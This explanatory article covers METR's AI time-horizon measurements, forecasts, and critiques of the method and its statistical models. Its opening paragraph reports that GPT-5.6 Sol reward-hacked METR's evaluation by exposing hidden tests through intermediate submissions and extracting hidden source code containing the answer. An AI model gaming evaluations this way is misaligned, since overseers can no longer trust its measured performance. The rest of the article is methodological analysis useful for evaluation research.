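OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often engaged in reward hacking, which METR calls cheating in this evaluation, and the model's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs. In one case the model used its intermediate submissions to expose a hidden set of tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold, though it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect the rate.

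| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Each rule has a fault. An agent that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so scoring the run as a failure can make the horizon too short. Scoring it as a success gives credit for work the agent did not do. Leaving the runs out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. This is why the upper limit is an implausible 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

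METR does not regard any of the three as a sound measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The suite had few long tasks, and cheating made some of them unusable. Adding more would make each one less critical, but it would not settle how to score an agent that finds a way around them.

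### Time Horizon 2

METR's update of 20 November 2026 uses a new set of longer tasks called Time Horizon 2. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the 50% horizon is doubling every 3.6 months (interval 2.1 to 4.9 months). They estimate that it will reach 200 hours, or five 40-hour work weeks, in July 2027 if the trend continues.

The most recent figure for a named model is approximate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This fits the extrapolation, since a horizon of 200 hours in July 2027 implies about 43 hours in November 2026 at one doubling every 3.6 months. It is also close to 40 hours, the top of the range that Cotra thought likely in January for the end of the year. It is well below the 100 hours Cotra guessed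 in March, although the tasks have changed since these forecasts.

The forecast of 200 hours is sensitive to the doubling time. Starting from 43 hours in November, a doubling time of 4.9 months would give only about 130 hours by July, and one of 2.1 months would give about 600. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, which adds some further uncertainty. If METR's staff overestimated the longest tasks by a larger proportion than the rest, the newest models would appear to have improved faster than they did.

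Cotra doubts that time horizons will stay meaningful at this length. Unlike an hour of debugging, an eight-hour job such as writing a simple browser game has separable parts, but they keep affecting each other. On a month-long project, however, a team can write a design document, divide the work and finish sooner than one person could. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to keep a project of any size moving, with some agents managing and others doing the separate tasks.

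Cotra thinks splitting long projects into separate pieces probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would separate projects that are merely big from those whose steps have to be done in order.

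In the November results, Kinniment and colleagues also found that agents succeed less often on costlier tasks and show poorer judgment when feedback is slow to arrive. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

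The usual explanation is that developers have achieved much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. A program can check thousands of times an hour whether code passes its tests, but nobody can check as quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice, so there is much less feedback to train on.

Models have still improved at the evaluation-design task. A year earlier, METR rated their designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But none of the designs was found to be useful, so the bar may be lower than what a researcher would adopt. There are also few such tests, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish. The doubling time of 3.6 months therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, and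 no comparable rate exists for tasks that require judgment.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which includes figures on the tasks its own researchers give to agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23% without human help in March 2026 and 46% in October. OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks its researchers delegate changed over those months. The increase overstates the agents' improvement if researchers learned to delegate work that suits agents, and understates it if they began delegating harder work.

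Agents' success varies widely with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents did well at monitoring the training of new models but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs models after training. A single success rate for "research tasks" therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

If agents succeed 46% of the time at tasks of two to four hours, their 50% horizon on this work is probably under three hours, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. The rates of improvement look much more similar. Going from 23% to 46% nearly triples the odds of success. On a success curve as steep as GPT-5's in the worked example, that corresponds to about 1.8 doublings of the horizon, or one every 3.8 months. This is close to METR's 3.6 months, but the match may be a coincidence, because the slope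 comes from a different model and different tasks, and the calculation ignores the change in the mix.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a less favourable comparison, using 80% success instead. From the companies' own data, Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times higher for OpenAI's model and 41 times higher for Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is widening for OpenAI, whose 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates predict.

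Naam estimates the benchmark horizons in this comparison indirectly, by converting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, into the horizon that METR would be expected to find. An 80% threshold is also hard to meet in everyday work, because a researcher may ask for something that is badly specified or impossible, whereas METR removes faulty tasks. If more than a fifth of researchers' requests were impossible at every length, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Naam's critics have also raised the problem of impossible tasks, which affects the 80% figures much more than the 50% ones.

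## Whether human working time measures difficulty for AI

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's formula treats every doubling of human time alike, so going from four seconds to eight must also add as much difficulty as going from four hours to eight.

Human working time may not reliably measure difficulty for AI. Models can quickly do some work that takes people a long time. Epoch AI noted in a 2025 essay on METR's results that models could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read. Models also struggle with some tasks that people find quick. Clicking on a small button takes a person about a second, but misplaced clicks caused most of the failures in one early test of models on ordinary desktop software.

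### A flat stretch from two minutes to 30

The most direct check is to estimate how hard each task is for AI, based on which models pass it, and compare that with how long it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, did this in October 2026 with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models.

They started from a version of METR's formula in which all models share one slope, *β*, and differ only in ability. METR had found in March that this version predicts results on unseen task families better than the standard one, in which each model has its own slope. Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve:

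logit *p*(*t*) = *α* − *β* *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here *α* is the model's ability, and *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. *f* is a spline, a curve made of short pieces that join smoothly. It can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it cannot slope downward. All 26 models share the same *f*. METR had also tried splines, but it fitted a separate one to each model, and they predicted no better than the straight line.

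Nguyen and Fithian also built a model from item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised tests. Each task's difficulty is *f*(log₂ *t*) plus two random terms, one shared by its task family and one specific to the task, so two tasks with the same human time can differ in difficulty. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI model at one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%, so six runs at one task give much less information about an AI model than one run at each of six tasks.

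Both new models predicted results on held-out task families better than the straight line did on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's accuracy measures. For most individual AI models, though, the gain is too small to distinguish from chance.

The fitted *f* is close to a straight line over most of the range, which supports METR's assumption, but it is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new estimates differ most from METR's for the models that METR placed between two and 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. All the curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction mostly affects the estimates for the GPT-4 generation and barely changes the horizons that people quote today.

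Nguyen and Fithian then dropped time and plotted each model's ability, *α*. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons do. METR fits its line to a model's results on the whole suite, so one local bend has little effect on the model's position. The chart therefore seems to space models quite fairly by ability on these tasks, but its labels in minutes are wrong in the flat stretch.

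Even so, the line may not stay straight for tasks longer than the present limit of 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that *f* could flatten or steepen again beyond that limit, and that a straight-line fit would not show the change.

Tasks of equal length also vary in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that this makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. According to Moss, METR's figures describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, but unusually hard tasks shorten the horizon more than unusually easy ones lengthen it. Moss adds that correcting this would move forecasts by at most about a year, because the error affects all models alike.

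A tenfold error is hard to reconcile with the later work. The item-response model includes this variation and averages over it, yet its curves for the strongest models are almost the same as the simple ones. METR's experiments with other curves mostly made the 80% horizons longer. The 80% figures are clearly less certain than the 50% ones, but the evidence doesn't show that they are too long.

### Errors in the human times

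All these fits treat each task's human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler dropped that assumption in the reanalysis of 29 November 2026. As earlier sections reported, this changed the doubling times and confidence intervals only slightly. Random errors in the human times have little effect because they differ from task to task and largely cancel.

An error that shifts all the tasks in the same direction does not cancel out. ErnestScribbler calculates that every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3 if METR's baseliners, as a group, were faster or slower than typical skilled workers by as much as individual baseliners differ from each other. GPT-5's horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes could then be anywhere from about an hour and a half to eight hours. That range is nearly the same as METR's confidence interval for GPT-5, but the interval does not account for this kind of error, so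 the two uncertainties have to be added together.

METR times only successful attempts, which is one likely source of such an error. If three people finish a task in two, three and four hours and three others give up after five, this method gives a human time of 2.9 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) roughly corrects for this in one set of computer tasks by dividing the times by people's success rate. In this example, that would double the human time to 5.8 hours.

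The rule may also change whose times are counted. Nearly everybody finishes the easy tasks, but if only the best people finish the hard ones, the times for hard tasks come from stronger baseliners. ErnestScribbler identifies this as the one bias that could change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data needed to test for it. If the bias exists, the longest tasks would take an ordinary baseliner longer than METR lists, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

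### Computer use, driving and video

In a 2025 study of other domains, METR used nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate human times and find public scores. It fitted the same kind of curve to each, allowing for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed a *β* of 0.6, the average on its software tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

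| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's driving system | found by a different method | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful figure | – |

OSWorld consists of simple tasks on an ordinary desktop computer. According to Epoch AI, the median task takes a human about 112 seconds, and people complete about 73% of the tasks. The benchmark's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests that the models often chose the right action but clicked in the wrong place. But METR found a similar gap between computer use and software work on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure, so inaccurate clicking probably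 doesn't explain the whole gap. Because computer use was improving about as fast as software work, METR estimated that it was roughly two years behind.

Tesla's driving system improved much more slowly. Its horizon doubled about once every 20 months, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that time. Unlike a programming task, a drive has no set difficulty, and METR regards mean time between failures as already a valid measure for driving. Driving was the only domain in the study that involved the physical world and the only one measured outside a benchmark. Either difference could explain the slower progress, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

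METR also tests whether a time horizon is meaningful in a given domain. It leaves a domain out of the main analysis if more than half the models have a *β* below 0.25. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. A model that succeeds half the time at one-hour tasks would succeed 27% of the time at 16-hour tasks, compared with 8% at a *β* of 0.6.

For questions about videos, the time a person needs is a poor measure of difficulty for AI. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its success rate would not fall to 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long, and the resulting time horizon of about 17 hours would be almost useless as a measure of what the model can do.

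METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the length of the video. A question about a feature film may need only two or three moments from it, and a person with a video player can skip straight to them. To check whether irrelevant footage obscured the effect of length, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the segments that matter for each answer. Success fell by less than one percentage point for each doubling of the relevant footage, and the confidence interval included zero. These results concern video length, which is a poor guide to how long a person needs to answer. Measured human times might predict difficulty better, but METR could not find any.

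Price also fails as a substitute for human working time. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, how often OpenAI's o1 succeeded was not significantly related to what the jobs paid. This surprised METR, since the skills involved seem close to those in its own task suite.

Even where human working time and AI success are clearly related, the method can give absurdly long horizons if the domain suits machines. Epoch AI cites a rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which chess computers of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days. These did not lead to long horizons in other domains, and nothing in the method's mathematics would have indicated that.

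### Text tasks from ordinary jobs

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do at work. It included only tasks with a substantial text component on which a model might save at least a tenth of the time. Experienced workers estimated how long each task takes and rated the models' answers from 1 to 9, where 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits.

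On average the models reached that standard 60% of the time, and task length made little difference. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the logit of success by 0.27, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data in the same way, the logit fell by 1.08.

A slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase is a *β* of about 0.08 in METR's units, far below the 0.25 cut-off. The steepest slope among the 22 job families, for personal care and service, is only 0.12. In about half the families, including legal work, the slope was indistinguishable from zero. Legal work also had the lowest success rate, 49.8%, so a type of work can be hard for AI even if its longer tasks are no harder than its shorter ones.

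The flat slope makes doubling times misleading. Mertens and colleagues calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months from their data, which sounds faster than almost anything METR has reported. But at a *β* of 0.08, a model can double its horizon by raising its success rate on a given task from 50% to 52%. At METR's typical *β* of 0.6, the same doubling requires a rise from 50% to 65%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates directly. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

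Mertens and colleagues tried to explain why their slope differs so much from METR's. Removing METR's shortest tasks barely narrowed the gap, and fitting each model separately didn't narrow it much either. Errors in the workers' time estimates could flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. The researchers suspect the gap comes from the kinds of tasks used. METR's are mostly technical and have one checkable result, while theirs cover many kinds of knowledge and often have no single right answer.

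The study's design may partly explain why long and short tasks looked equally hard. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the models had to reply in at most 700 words, with no files to edit and no software to operate. If a report takes an analyst three days, the analyst may spend two and a half of them finding and checking the figures. A prompt that supplies the figures removes most of that work and leaves a short task. The results are therefore good evidence that human time predicts little when a model writes a single answer, but weaker evidence about agents that have to do the whole job.

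### Messy tasks

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that it is impossible to draw meaningful conclusions from the chart, partly on the basis of METR's own data. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 ways in which real work tends to be messier than a test, such as surroundings that change on their own, and scored every task of a minute or longer against the list. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result, because these tasks are closest to an engineer's real work.

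METR doesn't dispute the finding, and its original report named much lower performance on "messier" tasks as a limitation of early 2025 models. Kwa and colleagues defended the trend by noting that success rose at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, though they conceded that it was lower on the messier ones. Their comparison covers only the kinds of messiness in METR's suite, and METR acknowledges in its later study that nobody knows how far benchmarks differ from real work, or whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress. The figures from inside OpenAI in the previous section suggest that the gap in level is large, but they conflict on whether the rate of progress differs.

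A task that is quick for a person can also be hard for an AI that lacks context. Epoch AI asked why nobody had automated email when models could already write a decent message in seconds. In a sample of real emails, the obstacle was usually that the model didn't know the recipient's schedule, interests or earlier conversations. METR's tasks include everything the solver needs, so they leave out the parts of a job that depend on already knowing the situation.

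Automatic scoring adds to the difficulty because it rules out tasks whose results need judgment, and METR notes that tasks that are easy to score are also easy for developers to train on. In November, METR responded by adding tasks scored by its own researchers, a change that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed, according to Newsroom America. Worker ratings collected by Mertens and colleagues give some idea of how human judgment affects the results. In their study, the success rate fell from 60% for an acceptable answer to 49.7% for one as good as an average worker's and 27% for a better one, but the slope of success against task length hardly changed.

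Witkin also argues that models may have memorised some answers. About a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, and Witkin estimates that almost two thirds of the tasks in METR's original suite carried some risk of contamination. But when METR left out the public tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the 50% horizons of most models other than Claude Opus 4.6 changed by only 5% to 10%, and some increased. Widespread memorisation should have produced a larger and more consistent drop.

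### Who sets the human times

Witkin's most damaging objection is about the baseliners. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original suite has only about three successful attempts for each HCAST task. METR also paid them by the hour, which Witkin thinks gave them an incentive to work slowly. This point seems weaker than the others, given the bonuses for speed and the number of people who gave up early.

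The evidence on context is harder to rebut. METR reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. This may help explain the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. If reading time varies from task to task for reasons unrelated to difficulty, a 15-minute task may be no harder than a five-minute one.

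METR also timed people on real issues from its own code, and the engineers who maintained the code were five to 18 times faster than the baseliners. METR in effect replies that human time means the time of a skilled person who is new to the project. An agent is also new to the project, so the comparison is a fair measure of ability, but it is misleading for an employer, whose staff already know the code. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would correspond to between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours of a maintainer's time.

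### Trend, ranking and absolute length

Defenders of the chart often say that errors in the human times shift every horizon equally and so don't affect the trend. Witkin replies that the errors are probably unequal, because expertise may save far more time on a long task than on a short one. If the human times were right for the shortest tasks but five times too long for the longest, the horizon would have doubled about 12 times instead of 14 between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6, making the long-run doubling time about a fifth longer. There have been fewer doublings since GPT-4, so the same error would lengthen the recent doubling time by more than 40%, for example from four months to nearly six.

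Even with a large error of this kind, growth on software tasks would therefore still be rapid and exponential. The claim that growth has sped up since 2023 is more sensitive to such errors. Stronger baseliners on the hardest tasks would shift the estimate in the opposite direction, and we need more data to know which error is larger.

The similar trends in other domains offer less support than they appear to. Witkin, replying to a commenter on Transformer, objects that those benchmarks share METR's faults, because annotators guessed many of the human times and developers train their models for all of the tests. The first objection is partly correct by METR's own account, since for one mathematics contest METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. The nine benchmarks do not independently confirm the trend, and the study of work tasks by Mertens and colleagues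 shows that some domains have no meaningful doubling time.

The ranking of models is more reliable, because an error in a task's human time affects every model that attempts it. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, which don't depend on units of time, give nearly the same ranking. The gaps between neighbouring models are less reliable. When METR changed its task suite in January, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose by 11%, much less than GPT-5's. Opus 4.5 stayed ahead, but the ratio of its horizon to GPT-5's fell from about 2.1 to 1.5.

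The claim about absolute length is the weakest of the three, and some forecasts depend on it. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay sceptical of the approach, cites METR's suggestions that substantially automating AI research may require a horizon of tens of hours, and that causing catastrophic harm to society may require a horizon of a month. The essay questions whether a horizon describes ability even in people, since it is hard to say what Isaac Newton's horizon would have been. A threshold in hours also needs to specify the kind of task and the kind of worker, because either can change a horizon severalfold.

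## How success falls as tasks get longer

METR's logistic curve describes how an agent's success falls as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain why. The simplest explanation is that longer tasks have more steps, and the agent can fail at any of them.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of success is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time:

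*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

If steps fail independently and any failure ends the task, an agent that is 99% reliable per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 95%, that length falls to between 13 and 14 steps. Small gains in reliability per step therefore make much longer tasks feasible. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles the length to about 138 steps.

Agents also repair some of their errors. If an agent repairs a share *r* of them, each step has a probability of (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) of making the task fail. With *p* at 99% and *r* at 90%, that probability is 0.1%, and the model's 50% point rises from 69 steps to about 690, as it would if the agent made a tenth as many errors and repaired none.

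The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that the task needs every step, that all steps are equally reliable, and that they are independent, so an error-free start doesn't make the next step any more likely to succeed. The version with recovery also assumes that repairs take no extra steps, cause no new errors, and work as well late in a run as early on.

The success rate on long tasks can be very different if errors at each step are not independent. Suppose an agent never errs on nine out of ten tasks, but gets each step of the tenth right only 90% of the time. Averaged over all tasks, it gets the first step right 99% of the time. From that average, the formula gives a 50% success rate on 69-step tasks, but the agent completes about 90% of them because all its errors fall on the same tenth of tasks.

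*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that each step has at least a probability *p* of being correct when all earlier steps were correct. The chance of *n* correct steps is then at least *p*ⁿ, even if the steps are not independent. At 95% per step, an agent might complete only 0.6% of 100-step tasks without an error. The paper then adds outside checks. With a check at least every 13 steps, and a 99% chance that each check corrects any errors, the risk that any of the eight checks leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. That limit rises to 33% if each check works 90% of the time.

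### Ord's half-life

Counting steps is awkward for software tasks, because nobody agrees on what one step is. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human time instead. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of work, given no failure so far, is always the same. The minutes are those a person would need. Success then falls exponentially, as radioactive material decays:

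success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with an eight-hour horizon would therefore complete a 16-hour task a quarter of the time, because that is like completing two eight-hour tasks in a row.

The model also gives the horizon at any other success rate *q* as *h* × log₂(1/*q*), where *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth, as in the 69-step calculation but with minutes in place of steps. Ord calculates that if horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after.

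Ord thought a constant hazard rate was a natural starting point because it would arise if long tasks consist of many subtasks and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. That would suggest that agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes. A constant hazard rate would also explain why Kwa and colleagues found nearly equal doubling times in METR's data, 207 days for the horizon at 50% success and 204 days at 80%. If the hazard rate halves every seven months, horizons at every success rate double every seven months.

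The early data fitted the half-life model only roughly. The model predicts an 80% horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or about a third of its length. METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across AI models, though, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

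GPT-5, with its 50% horizon of 137 minutes, gives a more detailed test:

| | Half-life model | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 2 minutes | about 30 seconds |
| Success on 30-minute tasks | 86% | 78% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 30% | 39% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 9% | 26% |

The half-life model is too optimistic about short tasks and too pessimistic about long ones. But METR's column also comes from a fitted curve rather than a count of successes, and it predates the March correction, which made the curves steeper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refitted METR's public data with a slightly different procedure and got a GPT-5 curve steep enough to put the 80% horizon at about 0.29 of the 50% horizon, close to Ord's 0.32. On such a curve, GPT-5 would succeed at about 20% of eight-hour tasks if its 50% horizon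 stayed the same, still more than twice what the half-life model predicts.

The half-life model fits Claude Opus 4.6 much worse. It predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, but METR's estimate is just over one. A few failures on very easy tasks can cause much of such a gap, as the experiment with altered results showed. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its curve raise the 80% horizons of recent AI models by as much as 100%, but even doubling Opus 4.6's estimate would leave it well short of four hours.

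### Does the hazard rate fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard rate by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts fail. It adds one parameter, *κ*, to Ord's formula:

success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*κ*)

When *κ* is 1, this is Ord's model. When *κ* is above 1, the hazard rate rises over time, as it does for a part that wears out. When *κ* is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found *κ* below 1 for every model, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. Larger models failed less often overall, but their *κ* was no lower.

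Ord accepted this result in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He did so because *κ* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

METR's baseliners had a *κ* of about 0.37, lower than that of any of the best models. If a person and an agent with a *κ* of 0.6 had the same 50% horizon, the person would succeed at 22% of tasks eight times that long, and the agent at 9%. On tasks an eighth as long, the agent would succeed at 82% and the person at 73%. Hamilton suggests that people are better at correcting errors. But the human data are weak evidence for this because many baseliners got bored or gave up early. Those failures would lower people's success on short tasks and flatten the curve.

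A more basic problem with reading a falling hazard rate from these curves is that they compare different tasks of different lengths. METR did not track when agents failed during a single long task. If some tasks are easier than others, the hazard rate can appear to fall even when it is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It would succeed at 73% of one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard rate would then imply 8% success on eight-hour tasks, but the agent would succeed at 36% of them because it would still complete most of the easier ones. Ord described this effect in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

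Zhao proves that the effect can account for the whole pattern. Any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, or from tasks whose hazard rate rises. Hamilton's results therefore cannot show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the hazard rate is constant. If it is, and the task has a half-life of *h*, one run succeeds with probability 2^(−*t*/*h*). Two runs both succeed with probability 2^(−2*t*/*h*), which is also the chance that one run would succeed at a similar task twice as long. Over the whole suite, two successes in two runs should therefore be as common at one hour as single successes are at two hours. If the hazard rate rises during a task, single successes would fall to that level before two hours, and if it falls,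 they would do so after two hours.

In METR's data, Zhao found a typical factor of about 1.4 for the strongest models on Time Horizon 1.1 and 1.3 on the original suite. None of Zhao's main analyses gave a confidence interval entirely above two, so they show no sign of a falling hazard rate. The evidence for a rising hazard rate is less solid, because when Zhao used only the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks with measured human times, none of the ten strongest models had an interval entirely below two.

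All of this assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of that assumption by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic. The model got all 24 steps of a 24-step chain right in 87% of runs, but only 72% when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. Longer tasks can therefore make the same early steps harder. METR's data record only final outcomes, so they can't be used to distinguish this effect from a rising hazard rate. Zhao recommends that evaluators record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints.

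### Half the tasks or half the attempts

An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall. This could mean that it has an even chance at each task, as people often assume, or that it always succeeds at half of them and never at the rest. The truth is in between. METR found that tasks near GPT-5's horizon split about evenly into ones it always solved, ones it never solved and ones with mixed results.

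The distinction matters most to anyone who runs an agent more than once. The table compares the two cases, assuming that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each run of the third of tasks with mixed results.

| | Every task has a 50% chance | Always, never and mixed, a third each |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| A second run succeeds after a success | 50% | 83% |
| A second run succeeds after a failure | 50% | 17% |
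| At least one of four runs succeeds | 94% | 65% |
| All four runs succeed | 6% | 35% |

Retrying a failed task is therefore much less useful than the headline rate implies, and a first success is much more reassuring. If a company finds that its agent can produce a weekly report correctly, it can expect the agent to keep doing so, at least while the task stays the same. A developer whose agent has just failed to fix a bug should probably change the instructions or the model before spending money on three more runs. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency for repeated runs to agree across METR's data, not just with GPT-5.

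The dispute over Moss's claim that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long also comes from variation between tasks. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* distinguishes how long a task of average difficulty for its length can be before success falls below 80% from how long a randomly chosen task can be. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's model gives about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and five minutes for a randomly chosen one, while METR's figure was 42 minutes.

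Moss had assumed METR was answering the first question. METR staff replied in the comments that their curve comes closer to answering the second, since it uses every run at every task. Moss accepted the original description was wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a model that averages over random tasks, and its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspects Moss's figure is so low because the model treats errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

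### Success in every run

Evaluators measure consistency with pass^*k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs at the same task. Six runs form 15 pairs. If an agent succeeds in four of the six runs, then both runs succeed in six of the pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 6/15, or 40%. Squaring the single-run success rate gives 44%, which is slightly too high for a single task.

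Over a whole suite, the error is reversed, and raising the single-run success rate to the fourth power underestimates pass^4. If an agent always succeeds at half the tasks and never at the rest, its single-run rate and pass^4 are both 50%, but the calculation gives about 6%. Zhao notes that Tran-Truong and Le (2026) use this gap to detect hidden differences in difficulty between tasks.

Merlet Echavarría (2026) used METR's data to turn pass^4 into a time horizon. According to Zhao, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs is on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If that ratio held for Claude Opus 4.6, its horizon would shrink from about 12 hours to about five.

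That drop is smaller than luck alone would produce. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, an agent would have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row only on tasks where each run had an 84% chance of success. For GPT-5, those tasks would be nearly eight times shorter than its 50% horizon on METR's published curve, or about 4.5 times shorter on Zhao's steeper curve. An agent's failures on METR's suite therefore come more from tasks it can't do than from tasks it does only some of the time.

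A high pass^*k* doesn't show that an agent is reliable on new work. It measures how consistently the agent succeeds when it repeats one task, and the same agent can fail a different task every time. Someone with a different task every day needs the 80% or 99% horizon, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds at that rate.

### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

The half-life model and METR's logistic curve give 99% horizons for GPT-5 that differ by a factor of four, and the Weibull curve gives a shorter horizon than either. Ord reports that the Weibull curve makes 99% horizons about 20 times shorter than the logistic curve does, which would put GPT-5's at less than two seconds. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, with each fitting better for seven AI models. The two curves agree in the middle, where most of the data are,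 and differ at the ends.

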